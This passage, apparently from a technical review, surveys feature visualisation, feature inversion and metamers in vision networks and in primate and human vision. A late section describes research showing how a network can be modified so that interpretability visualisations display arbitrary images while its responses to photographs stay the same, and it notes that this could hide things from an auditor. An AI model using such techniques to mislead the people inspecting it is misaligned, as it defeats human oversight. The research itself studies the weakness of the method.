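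The unit responds strongly to the noise-like images, so they are valid examples of inputs that can drive it, not errors in the calculation. To find which features of ordinary photographs drive the unit, a researcher has to use some knowledge of photographs.

### From pixel penalties to a change of basis

Several images give the first voxel in the three-pixel example its maximum response, and they differ only in the right-hand pixel. If we treat that voxel as a network unit, the penalty determines which of these images the search returns.

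| Search | Image returned |
|---|---|
| No penalty, random start | (1, 1, u), where u is the random starting value |
| Penalty of ½‖x‖² | (1, 1, 0) |
| Penalty on squared differences between neighbours | (1, 1, 1) |

In real networks, a penalty on ‖x‖² stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. It also pulls pixels that don't affect the unit's response towards the average image. The penalty doesn't depend on how neighbouring pixels relate, so much fine-grained noise remains.

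Penalties on roughness deal with the noise more directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, use a version of total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]^(β/2)

With β = 1, the penalty is no larger for one abrupt edge than for a gradual change of the same total size, so edges can stay sharp. This setting left isolated spikes in the image, though. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out. In both cases the penalty adds smooth areas that the network may not require.

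Yosinski and colleagues instead blurred the image slightly every few steps, which removes fine noise but also real edges and fur. They combined blurring with setting a pixel to zero if its value or its effect on the activation was small, which leaves an object on a plain background. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four by eye. For the category "gorilla", some of these combinations emphasise broad shapes, some fine detail, and some only sparse outlines. These differences come from the settings, since the network was the same each time.

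Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels at each step, before the program calculates the gradient. This rules out patterns that activate the unit only when they are exactly aligned with the network's grid. The images become crisper, but they can no longer show whether the unit is sensitive to small shifts. According to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, jitter does not correct unnatural colours or stop fragments from repeating. An image for "ostrich" may contain several heads and no bodies, because each extra head raises the activation and none of these penalties discourages it.

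Olah and colleagues also changed the basis in which the search takes its steps. They describe the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that broad and fine waves have equal energy in typical photographs, and separate the colours into uncorrelated components. If the image is x = Bz, where z contains the new coordinates, a gradient step on z changes the image by

Δx = η BBᵀg

Here g is the ordinary pixel gradient and η is the step size. The matrix BBᵀ makes the image change faster in the ways that photographs usually vary.

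The change of basis affects the picture even without a penalty. Suppose that in typical three-pixel images neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and the two outer pixels 0.25, and that these correlations are used as BBᵀ. The pixel gradient of the example unit is (1, 1, 0), so each step is proportional to (1.5, 1.5, 0.75), and a search that starts from black ends at (1, 1, 1/2). The right-hand pixel is now grey because pixels in typical images tend to be bright together. The set of best images stays the same, but the change of basis influences which of them the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in their own pictures came from this effect and how much from a faster search.

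### A trained generator as the prior

The priors so far are simple rules about pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) instead used a trained generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations they produced in a higher layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. It was trained to produce images that were close to the originals in pixels and in features, and that another network could not tell from real photographs.

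To visualise a unit, they kept both networks fixed and searched over the code y:

y* = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

This prior rules out every image that the generator cannot produce. The generator's input is a code of 4,096 numbers, so its images lie on a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions in the 154,587-dimensional space of all images, and they contain little of the usual noise. The generator contributes realistic colours and textures, and often a single coherent object such as a table lamp. But a realistic image is not evidence of a strong response, since Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

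They also tested whether the pictures reflect the unit or only the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each with 1,000 ordinary ImageNet categories and 1,000 altered copies. They made the copies by shuffling the quarters of each photograph for one network, swapping its colour channels for another, and blurring it for the third. The researchers then visualised the category units with the original generator. Units for the altered categories gave cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while units for the ordinary categories often gave normal-looking pictures.

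This is good evidence that the generator does not impose normal colours, sharpness and layout on every unit. It is weaker evidence about the details of any one picture. The alterations were large and affected whole categories, and the researchers judged the results by eye, so the test could miss smaller additions by the generator, such as a wooden table under every lamp.

Other results in the paper show that the choice of generator matters. Generators built on lower layers of CaffeNet usually produced pictures with repeated fragments instead of coherent objects, and even the best generator produced poor faces. Quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet, classifiers that differ from CaffeNet in design but were trained on the same photographs. Their greater depth may be part of the reason, but someone comparing two networks through one generator could easily mistake a poor fit with the generator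 for a difference in what the networks had learned.

### Matching a whole layer

Activation maximisation makes one number as large as possible. In feature inversion, the aim is to match many numbers at once. Researchers record the activations of a whole layer for a particular photograph, then look for an image that reproduces them. This is stimulus reconstruction with a network in place of the brain. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

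‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

where Φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces and Φ₀ is the recorded list. They start from random noise and use only general penalties on pixel range and roughness, so the method has no stored photographs to draw on. They applied it to each layer of a network much like CaffeNet.

| Layer | Number of activations | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|
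| First | about 290,000 | almost the whole image |
| Fifth | about 43,000 | a faithful but fuzzier photograph |
| Sixth and seventh | 4,096 each | parts similar to those in the original, but not identical |
| Eighth and last | 1,000 | some recognisable elements |

The first layer has more activations than the image has numbers, so it can keep almost all the information in the image. The last layer has only 1,000 activations, so wherever the network is smooth, there are at least 153,587 independent directions in which a small change to the image has no first-order effect on the output. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five visibly different images reconstructed from the same 1,000-number code. Reconstructions of a flamingo from the deepest layers contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at various positions and sizes. The exact number and arrangement of the birds apparently make little difference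 to these activations.

The loss of fine detail is harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the network keeps only a sketch of the object, but some of the smoothness must come from their roughness penalty, which was 100 times as strong for the deep layers as for the earliest ones. When they made the penalty 100 times weaker at the last layer, the mismatch in the activations fell from 8.5% to 5.3% of the typical distance between two photographs, but the picture barely resembled a natural image. They selected the penalties partly by how the results looked.

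One can also train a network to do the inversion in a single pass. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovering colours and rough contours from high layers and even from the predicted category probabilities. But an inverting network can learn which colours usually accompany a category, much as a library of film clips can supply colour to a brain decoder, so its success shows that the probabilities help to predict the colours, not that they determine them.

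### Weaker priors and several pictures

Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum from unpenalised search to choosing photographs from a dataset. Learned generators are close to the dataset end. They produce the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the prior.

The argument for a weaker prior is that it helps separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show a dog on grass, the unit may respond to the dog, the grass or both. A prior learned from such photographs may reproduce the combination even if the grass has no effect on the unit. With a weaker prior, grass is less likely to appear unless it increases the activation. Olah and colleagues made their own images with the change of basis and small random shifts, rotations and changes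 of scale, without a learned generator. They still regard the choice as a trade-off, because weaker priors also produce images less like the network's usual inputs.

They also recommend making several pictures for each unit, since one picture may show only one of the things that activate it. Random starts are not a reliable way to get variety, as Erhan and colleagues' results suggest. Olah and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards differences between pictures. For each picture, they calculate how strongly every pair of feature channels in a layer is active at the same places:

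Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j), summed over positions

The search then favours pictures that each activate the unit strongly but have G matrices dissimilar from one another. In one case, a single image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included pictures without eyes and with differently curved edges, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

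Rewarding difference can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, or makes the pictures differ in unnatural ways. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gets variety by sorting photographs into clusters and starting a search from the average of 15 images in each cluster. For some units, however, very different starting images led to nearly the same picture.

### A unit for cats and cars

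One unit in GoogLeNet responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. A calculation with invented numbers, leaving out the foxes, shows how different priors could change the image synthesised for this unit. Suppose the search can return four images, and each image's score is its activation minus a penalty, which is its implausibility multiplied by the strength of the prior. Cars are slightly more plausible than cats under the prior, perhaps because its training set contained more cars. The highest score in each column is in bold.

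| Image | Activation | Implausibility | Score at strength 0 | Strength 1.2 | Strength 1.8 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern | 40 | 30 | **40** | 4 | −14 | −50 |
| Mixture of cat and car parts | 15 | 4 | 15 | **10.2** | 7.8 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8.8 | **8.2** | 7 |
| Car | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | **7.5** |

Without a prior, the result is unreadable. A weak prior gives a mixture that contains evidence of both responses but is hard to interpret. Stronger priors give a clear picture of only one object. At the highest strength, the picture shows a car, although the unit responds more strongly to the cat. Someone who saw only this picture could not tell that the prior had determined which object appeared.

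A reward for variety helps here. At a strength of 1.8, the cat and the car have almost equal scores, so even a small reward would produce one picture of each. Looking at real photographs also helps, if one looks at enough of them. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers, yet its nine most activating image patches contain no flowers.

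Even a complete set of pictures would not show whether this unit responds to cats and cars as two separate features or to some shape or texture they share that people do not notice. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a similar unit, whose synthesised image looks like a turtle wearing goggles. Photographs of turtles, divers, sharks, bells and trucks all activate it. The unit may respond to several kinds of object or just to a rounded outline, and maps of the pixels that contributed most did not settle which. Later researchers measured such invariances more directly, and also tested whether synthesised pictures help people predict what a unit will do. Olah and colleagues took the cat-and-car unit as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to visualise and that combinations of units may be more meaningful, although they had almost no idea how to choose the combinations.

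## Different stimuli with the same response, 2018–2026

From about 2018, researchers increasingly mapped the whole set of images that produce the same response, called a level set, instead of picking one image from it. Some searched for images that differed as much as possible while the response stayed nearly the same. Others synthesised an image that produced the same network response as a given photograph, then tested whether people could recognise it. Both approaches build on vision scientists' long-standing use of metamers, which are different stimuli that look the same, to find out what people cannot see.

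### Metamers in colour and peripheral vision

The classic metamers are lights that look identical but contain different wavelengths. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can match the colour of a single one, and the word to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. The eye has three types of cone cell, each with a response that is roughly a weighted sum of the light's energy across wavelengths. If we describe a light by its energy at 31 wavelengths, the cones reduce those 31 numbers to 3. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing any cone's response.

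If two different stimuli are metamers at an early stage of the visual system, meaning they produce the same response there, they are also metamers at every later stage, because those stages receive the same signal. The reverse does not hold, since a later stage may respond identically to stimuli that produce different responses at an earlier one.

Metamers also exist for spatial detail, which people see less well away from the centre of gaze. In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli modelled this loss by dividing an image into overlapping regions that grow with distance from the centre and keeping only a summary of each region's texture. The model's scale is a region's diameter divided by its distance from the centre, so at a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees out is 5 degrees wide. Observers could not tell apart pairs of images synthesised to have the same summaries, up to a scale of about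 0.5. Receptive fields in V2 grow at a similar rate, which suggested that V2 keeps roughly this information.

But Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) point out in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that these observers had compared synthesised images only with one another, never with the original photograph. Two patches of random noise also look alike, even if neither resembles the photograph whose brightness and contrast they match. When Wallis and colleagues included the originals, observers could easily pick them out at a scale of 0.5. The scale would have to fall to about 0.36 to hide the difference for textures such as grass or gravel, and to 0.22 or less for scenes with objects and long edges.

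The image from which synthesis starts also affects the results. Broderick and colleagues used a simpler model, which averages brightness and contrast energy in each region. Observers could not tell apart two images synthesised from white noise at scales up to about 0.25, but the limit was only 0.07 when one of the two was the original. For one observer, who also compared images whose synthesis started from other photographs, the limit was 0.11. The likely explanation is that searches from white noise end in a small part of the level set, where the images look much alike. Similar samples are therefore weak evidence that the level set is small.

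### Rewarding differences between images

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, search for a whole batch of images at once. Like Olah and colleagues, they extend activation maximisation with a reward for variety. They maximise

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢ≠ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is the unit's total activation across the batch. P(xᵢ) in the second term is the probability of image xᵢ under a trained model of natural images. The third term, weighted by λ, rewards distance between the two most similar images in the batch.

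Using the smallest distance rather than the average prevents the search from returning copies. Suppose a unit responds equally to a striped pattern at any phase, which is the position of the stripes within their cycle. A batch with three copies at 0° and three at 180° has an average phase difference of 108° between pairs. Six patterns spaced evenly around the cycle have the same average, but their smallest difference is 60°, compared with 0° in the batch with copies.

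Cadena and colleagues first tested the method on a model of a complex cell, a type of V1 neuron that responds to stripes of a particular orientation and width, almost regardless of phase. If a cell were perfectly invariant to phase, starting the search from random images might be enough to reveal this, since every phase would produce the same response. Real cells are probably less invariant. Suppose the response at phase φ is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ. It never falls below 80% of its maximum, but a search that only increases the response will always move towards φ = 0, and the resulting image will look like that of a cell that responds to only one phase.

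In the simulation, four of six images converged on the single best phase without the reward for variety. With a suitable reward, the six images spread evenly over all phases. A stronger reward made them differ in ways that substantially lowered the response. The researchers therefore chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 80% of the maximum for the model cell and 90% for network units. Strictly, this maps a region of strong responses rather than a single level set.

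They then applied the method to early and middle layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. In one layer of 256 units, the reward increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and a hundredfold for some units, while average activation fell by no more than 10%. Units in a network with the same design but random weights were much less invariant, so most of the invariance came from training.

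Texture units and shape units stood out. One texture unit responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. One shape unit responds to a circular form in the lower half of its receptive field and tolerates changes in colour and size. Cadena and colleagues also averaged pairs of images from the same batch. The averages still activated shape units strongly, but texture units responded much less. A blurred average of good candidates may therefore be a good candidate or a poor one, depending on the kind of invariance.

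ResNet-50, a classifier with a different design, had almost no phase-invariant units in comparable layers, even though it was trained on the same images and had similar accuracy. Two networks can therefore perform the same task about equally well while discarding different information.

The method probably misses some invariance. It measures the distance between two images by their activations in the layer just below the unit. If that layer already responds identically to two images, their distance is zero and the search does not favor them. The method therefore mainly reveals the information that the last step discards.

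### The shape of a level set

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, measured level sets in living neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They describe a neuron's response to all possible images as a landscape whose height is the firing rate, so the level sets are its contour lines. The neurons were in V1, the later area V4, and posterior inferotemporal cortex (pIT), which is later still and responds to more complex forms.

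The experiment had three steps:

1. A search algorithm adjusted the 4,096-number code of an image generator until the generated image drove the neuron as strongly as possible.
2. The researchers laid a two-dimensional grid of codes around this peak and displayed the corresponding images to the monkey.
3. They interpolated the firing rates between grid points and drew contours at 21 levels.

A contour around an isolated peak is a closed loop. Its form changes when the response level passes another peak or a saddle between peaks, or when the contour meets the edge of the grid, so the number of loops and open lines at each level roughly describes the landscape. In 90 such maps, pIT neurons more often had one sharp peak, while V1 neurons more often had broken landscapes with several peaks.

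One pIT neuron preferred a reddish-pink round object. The contour at 80% of its maximum response was a loop of images in which the object kept about the same shape while its colour passed through every hue. The neuron also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less strongly than to the best synthesised image. Most contours could not be described so simply. A level set in a space of d dimensions generally has d − 1 dimensions, so there are many ways to change an image without changing one neuron's response, and few of them are familiar ones such as rotation or a new colour.

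For a population of neurons, a metamer has to lie in the level set of every neuron at once. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a formula for the number of dimensions that remain near a given stimulus:

local dimension = d − r

Here d is the number of input dimensions and r is the rank of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each response changes with each input. The rank counts the independent directions in which a small change alters the responses. For the two voxels in the three-pixel example, d − r = 3 − 2 = 1, so the level set is a line. With the contrast voxel added, d − r = 3 − 3 = 0 at the white dot, so no small change leaves all three responses the same. But the level set consists of two separate points, the dot and its negative, which produce identical responses.

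A local calculation can miss very different images that produce the same response. To look for them, Wang and Ponce ran 792,000 searches in a ResNet-50, which they could explore more fully than a monkey's brain. For each unit, they looked for images that produced a fixed response but were as different as possible from the peak image. In every layer they tested, searches from random starts found images farther from the peak than searches that began at the peak. They concluded that the level sets, the sets of images that produce the same response, generally have several disconnected parts. In late layers, moving away from a peak lowered the response at a similar rate in all directions. Middle layers had elongated peaks, where the image could change a great deal in some directions with little effect on the response.

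These maps cover only images that the generator can produce, and the recordings from monkeys cover only a two-dimensional slice of those. The choice of generator also influences which alternatives appear. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) optimised images with two generators, one emphasising textures and the other objects. Many pIT neurons responded equally well to images from both.

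### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used metamers to compare networks with people. They synthesised the metamers by feature inversion, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, but without the penalties that make pictures look natural. If an image produces nearly the same response as a photograph at one stage of the network, it also does so at all later stages. Feather and colleagues accepted an image only if the responses matched far more closely than for random pairs of photographs and the network gave the image and the photograph the same category.

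In the test, people saw a photograph or a metamer and chose among 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. They recognised metamers from early network stages well. For the last stages of ten standard classifiers, recognition fell to near chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without category labels and for speech networks, where listeners had to identify one of 793 words.

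Suppose the original image shows an elephant and its metamer looks like static. From the matched stage onwards, the network has almost the same activations for both and classifies both as an elephant. People recognise the elephant only in the original, so human vision must keep some information that the network has discarded. Feather and colleagues asked people to categorise each image rather than judge whether the two looked the same, because a network trained only to recognise objects may reasonably discard details that people use for other purposes.

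Networks can also be sensitive to image changes that people don't notice. Adversarial perturbations, for example, are too small for people to notice but alter a network's answer. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) changed photographs along directions taken from a network's layers and asked eight observers to distinguish the altered images from the originals, viewed away from the centre of gaze. They adjusted the size of the changes according to each person's answers. People missed larger changes along early-layer directions than along late-layer ones, so this kind of mismatch was greater in early layers. Feather and colleagues found the worst mismatch in late layers, but they tested the opposite error, in which the network discards information that people can use.

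Adversarial training reduced the problem that Feather and colleagues found by making networks' metamers easier to recognise, although those from late stages remained harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. During this training, an algorithm perturbs each image to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right one anyway. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty when synthesising metamers for a standard network also helped, but less. Feather and colleagues avoided this penalty in their main experiments because it changes only the picture, not the network's invariances.

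Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, found that observers could barely distinguish photographs from images that produced matching responses in an adversarially trained network when they viewed them far from the centre of gaze. They could still easily detect images matched using a standard network.

Unrecognisable metamers show that a network's level set contains images that people would not group together. But not all its members look like noise, because the original photograph is also a member. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) makes this point with a gradient-free search. For late layers of standard networks, the paper reports images that were further from the original than metamers, but that other networks recognised much more accurately.

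### Matching several networks at once

Other networks also failed to recognise most of the late-stage metamers that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of the mismatch comes from invariances specific to each network. If so, an image that matches the photograph in several networks should be easier to recognise, because it must lie in all their level sets.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search took ten steps to match the activations in one network, moved on to the next, and repeated the cycle 4,000 times. They combined either convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, or vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly.

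Combining convolutional networks produced much more recognisable images for late layers. Other networks classified about 42% of these images correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. This is good evidence that the combination removes some peculiarities of individual networks, but weaker evidence about human vision, because networks did the classification. If all the networks share an invariance that people lack, neither the synthesis nor the classification will reveal it.

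The combined metamers of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. A natural appearance therefore does not guarantee that an image has kept the content of the original.

### Scenes that viewers accept as the same

In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) generated images that people mistake for a scene they remember, rather than images they cannot tell apart. Their system, MetamerGen, uses a diffusion model to generate a new photograph consistent with both detailed features from the places where a viewer looked and blurred features from the whole scene.

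In the experiment, 45 people looked at a photograph until they had fixated between one and ten places. After a five-second pause, they saw either the original or a generated version for a fifth of a second and judged whether it was the same scene. They accepted 29.4% of the generated scenes as the same. In a separate group, the system used randomly chosen places instead of the fixated ones, and the overall rate was 27.7%, not significantly different.

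The blurred view of the whole scene mattered more than the fixated details. In a further experiment, ten viewers accepted 54.5% of scenes generated from both sources, 45.8% of those generated from the blurred view alone, and 8.4% of those generated from the fixated details alone. These rates also depend on people's general readiness to answer "same", which may partly explain why they were higher than in the main experiment.

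This is a looser test than the one for colour metamers. A viewer may accept a changed scene because they never saw the altered detail, forgot it during the pause, or had too short a second glimpse to check. The diffusion model also adds plausible objects where the viewer did not look. A "same" answer shows only that the viewer tolerated those objects, not that they had seen or remembered them. The researchers excluded images with people, text and clocks because the generator's errors in these could have revealed that an image was generated.

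### Invariance in the brain and in its model

A brain decoder that compares images through an encoding model cannot distinguish two images if they evoke the same response in the measured voxels or if the model predicts the same response to both. The table shows the possible outcomes when a decoder selects between two images.

| | Model predicts different responses | Model predicts the same response |
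|---|---|---|
| **Real responses differ** | The recording can favour the right image | The recording contains useful information, but the decoder does not use it |
| **Real responses are the same** | The decoder may choose on the basis of noise | Only the prior can favour one image |

The contrast voxel in the three-pixel example illustrates both errors. Suppose its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the encoding model predicts a response of 1 to both the white dot and its negative. If the real voxel gives 0.8 to the dot and 1.2 to the negative, a measurement of 0.8 should favour the dot by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. But the decoder treats the two images as equally likely to produce that measurement, so its choice depends only on the prior. Now suppose the real voxel gives 1 to both images, but the model wrongly predicts 0.8 for the dot and 1.2 for the negative. If the measurement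 is 1.1, the decoder will favour the negative by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, although the response contains no information about which image was shown.

A network's invariances are easily mistaken for those of the neurons it models. Cadena and colleagues applied their method to a network trained to predict the responses of V1 neurons in monkeys. They found units that preferred a particular phase and units that responded to any phase, as in real V1, and concluded that V1 cells probably have no other major invariances. But because they searched the network rather than the neurons, they would have missed any invariance that the network had failed to learn from its training data.

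Feather and colleagues compared 26 visual networks and found no statistically significant relation between how well a network predicted responses in visual cortex and how recognisable its metamers were. One likely reason is that prediction tests use a limited set of images, whereas the search for metamers can go far outside it. A decoder with a strong image prior will not return images that look like static, but it may still return the wrong realistic photograph if the model predicts the same response to it as to the true one.

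An experimenter can find out where an invariance comes from by presenting two images that the model predicts will evoke the same response and recording the actual responses. If these differ by more than the noise, the invariance comes from the model. Asking people whether the images look different is easier, but it doesn't show whether the measured responses differ. A visible difference must affect activity somewhere in the brain, yet it may be averaged out within the measured voxels.

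## Testing synthesised images on people, networks and living neurons

A synthesised image always activates its unit strongly, because the search continues until it finds one that does. To explain the unit, the image should also help predict something the search didn't use, such as how the unit responds to other images. Researchers have tested this by asking people to make such predictions and by comparing how networks process synthetic images and photographs. Neuroscientists have also shown synthetic images to animals and people and recorded the response.

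### What people can predict from the pictures

In the first experiment on units in the middle layers of a network, participants saw two photographs and picked the one they thought activated a unit of GoogLeNet more strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, also showed them reference images at the sides of the screen, some of which activated the unit strongly and some weakly. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or ImageNet photographs. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a second one.

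Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. If a person knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On that assumption, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% with photographs.

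Photographs also made people more confident than synthetic images did and, on correct trials, about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. People scored slightly higher on units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random units, but the difference was not significant. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image per unit, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

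This task gives reference photographs an advantage because the candidates are also photographs. Suppose all the reference photographs show a dog on grass, and so does one of the two candidates. A participant can pick the right one without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Supporters value feature visualisation because it should separate such features, but the task barely tests this.

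Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder task to test it. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, the right answer is the copy with the head still visible. In all, 323 online workers and two of the researchers completed more than 12,000 trials.

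| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, several references | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | about 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The photographs lost their advantage in this task, and the two kinds of image helped about equally. People scored 60% with no references at all, presumably because they could often guess that covering the main object would matter more than covering the background. References of either kind raised the score by only about seven percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images, but neither did noticeably better. The researchers who took the test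 knew how it worked, but they did about as well as the online workers.

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had developed the visualisation method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful in every network for which the researchers made them. They made none for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. The synthetic images may have been at a disadvantage in the newer networks, since the researchers could adjust only the method's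 most important settings for each one.

The synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were considerably more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier to recognise. Photographs were still much more helpful.

The most worrying result in the 2023 study came from making the candidate images slightly less extreme. In the original task, the two candidates were the photographs that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers instead took candidates from around the 99th percentile of activation. Although these still activate the unit more than almost all other photographs, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell nearly to chance with synthetic images. The distribution of activations had a single smooth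 peak, so there was no sign that the unit behaved differently for the less extreme photographs. People had apparently learned to recognise the images that activated the unit most, but little else about the unit.

These scores measure how much a picture helps a person, which is not quite the same as its accuracy. People may find an accurate picture too strange to use, and they may guess correctly with the help of a misleading one. Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to find out whether it processes a synthetic image like a photograph.

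### Networks that produce misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that one can change a unit's visualisation almost at will without changing how the unit responds to photographs. They call a visualisation method unreliable if this is possible.

Their first technique exploits the fact that the search starts from random noise and never passes through anything resembling a photograph. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, including the unfinished images along the way. They then built a new unit, A, which amounts to the following:

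B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

Here k is larger than any activation. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. For an image partway through a search, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the units in the last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, so that each displayed the picture of a different unit. In another version, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because classifier E was right 99.5% of the time.

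The second technique, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. It adds a component that stays inactive until the unit's activation exceeds the highest level any photograph produces, so the component has no effect on photographs but dominates the search. With such components, the search produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, and the network's accuracy did not change.

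The three-pixel example shows why testing on ordinary images cannot detect this. The first voxel's response is x₁ + x₂. Suppose that in ordinary images the right-hand pixel is never brighter than 0.5, and consider a second voxel with the response

x₁ + x₂ + 4 max(0, x₃ − 0.5)

The two voxels respond identically to every ordinary image. But the second reaches its highest response, 4, only when all three pixels are white, so its picture always includes a white right-hand pixel, even though that pixel has no effect on its response to ordinary images.

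A company could in principle use these techniques to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this will ever be realistic, and present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. Altered networks aren't evidence that ordinary networks have the same problem, so the researchers devised a separate check.

### Comparing the paths through an ordinary network

If the picture for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for the category units in the last layer of an unaltered GoogLeNet. In each earlier layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They then placed each synthetic image on a scale:

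score = (v − d) / (s − d)

In this formula, v is the average correlation between a category's synthetic image and photographs of that category, s is the average between two photographs of the same category, and d is the average between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means the network processes the synthetic image as it would another photograph of the category. A score of 0 means a synthetic image of a cat, for example, correlates with photographs of cats no more strongly than photographs of other categories do.

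The scores were roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers are not surprising, since a synthetic image may differ considerably from a photograph in colour and fine texture. The low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because units there are supposed to respond to parts of objects, such as paws and ears.

The synthetic image and the photographs therefore reach the same output by largely different routes. The late-stage metamers in Feather and colleagues' experiments similarly matched photographs at one stage without resembling them at earlier stages. The check covers only one visualisation method and category units. Even a passing score would not prove that a picture is trustworthy, because similar activations can have different causes.

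### What the highest point of a function leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect visualisation could guarantee. If we know exactly which images give a unit its lowest and highest responses, and what those responses are, how well can we predict its response to any other image?

Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest responses always keeps the error to at most half the range. They prove that for an arbitrary neural network, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This remains true even if we know that the unit's response never falls when a pixel gets brighter.

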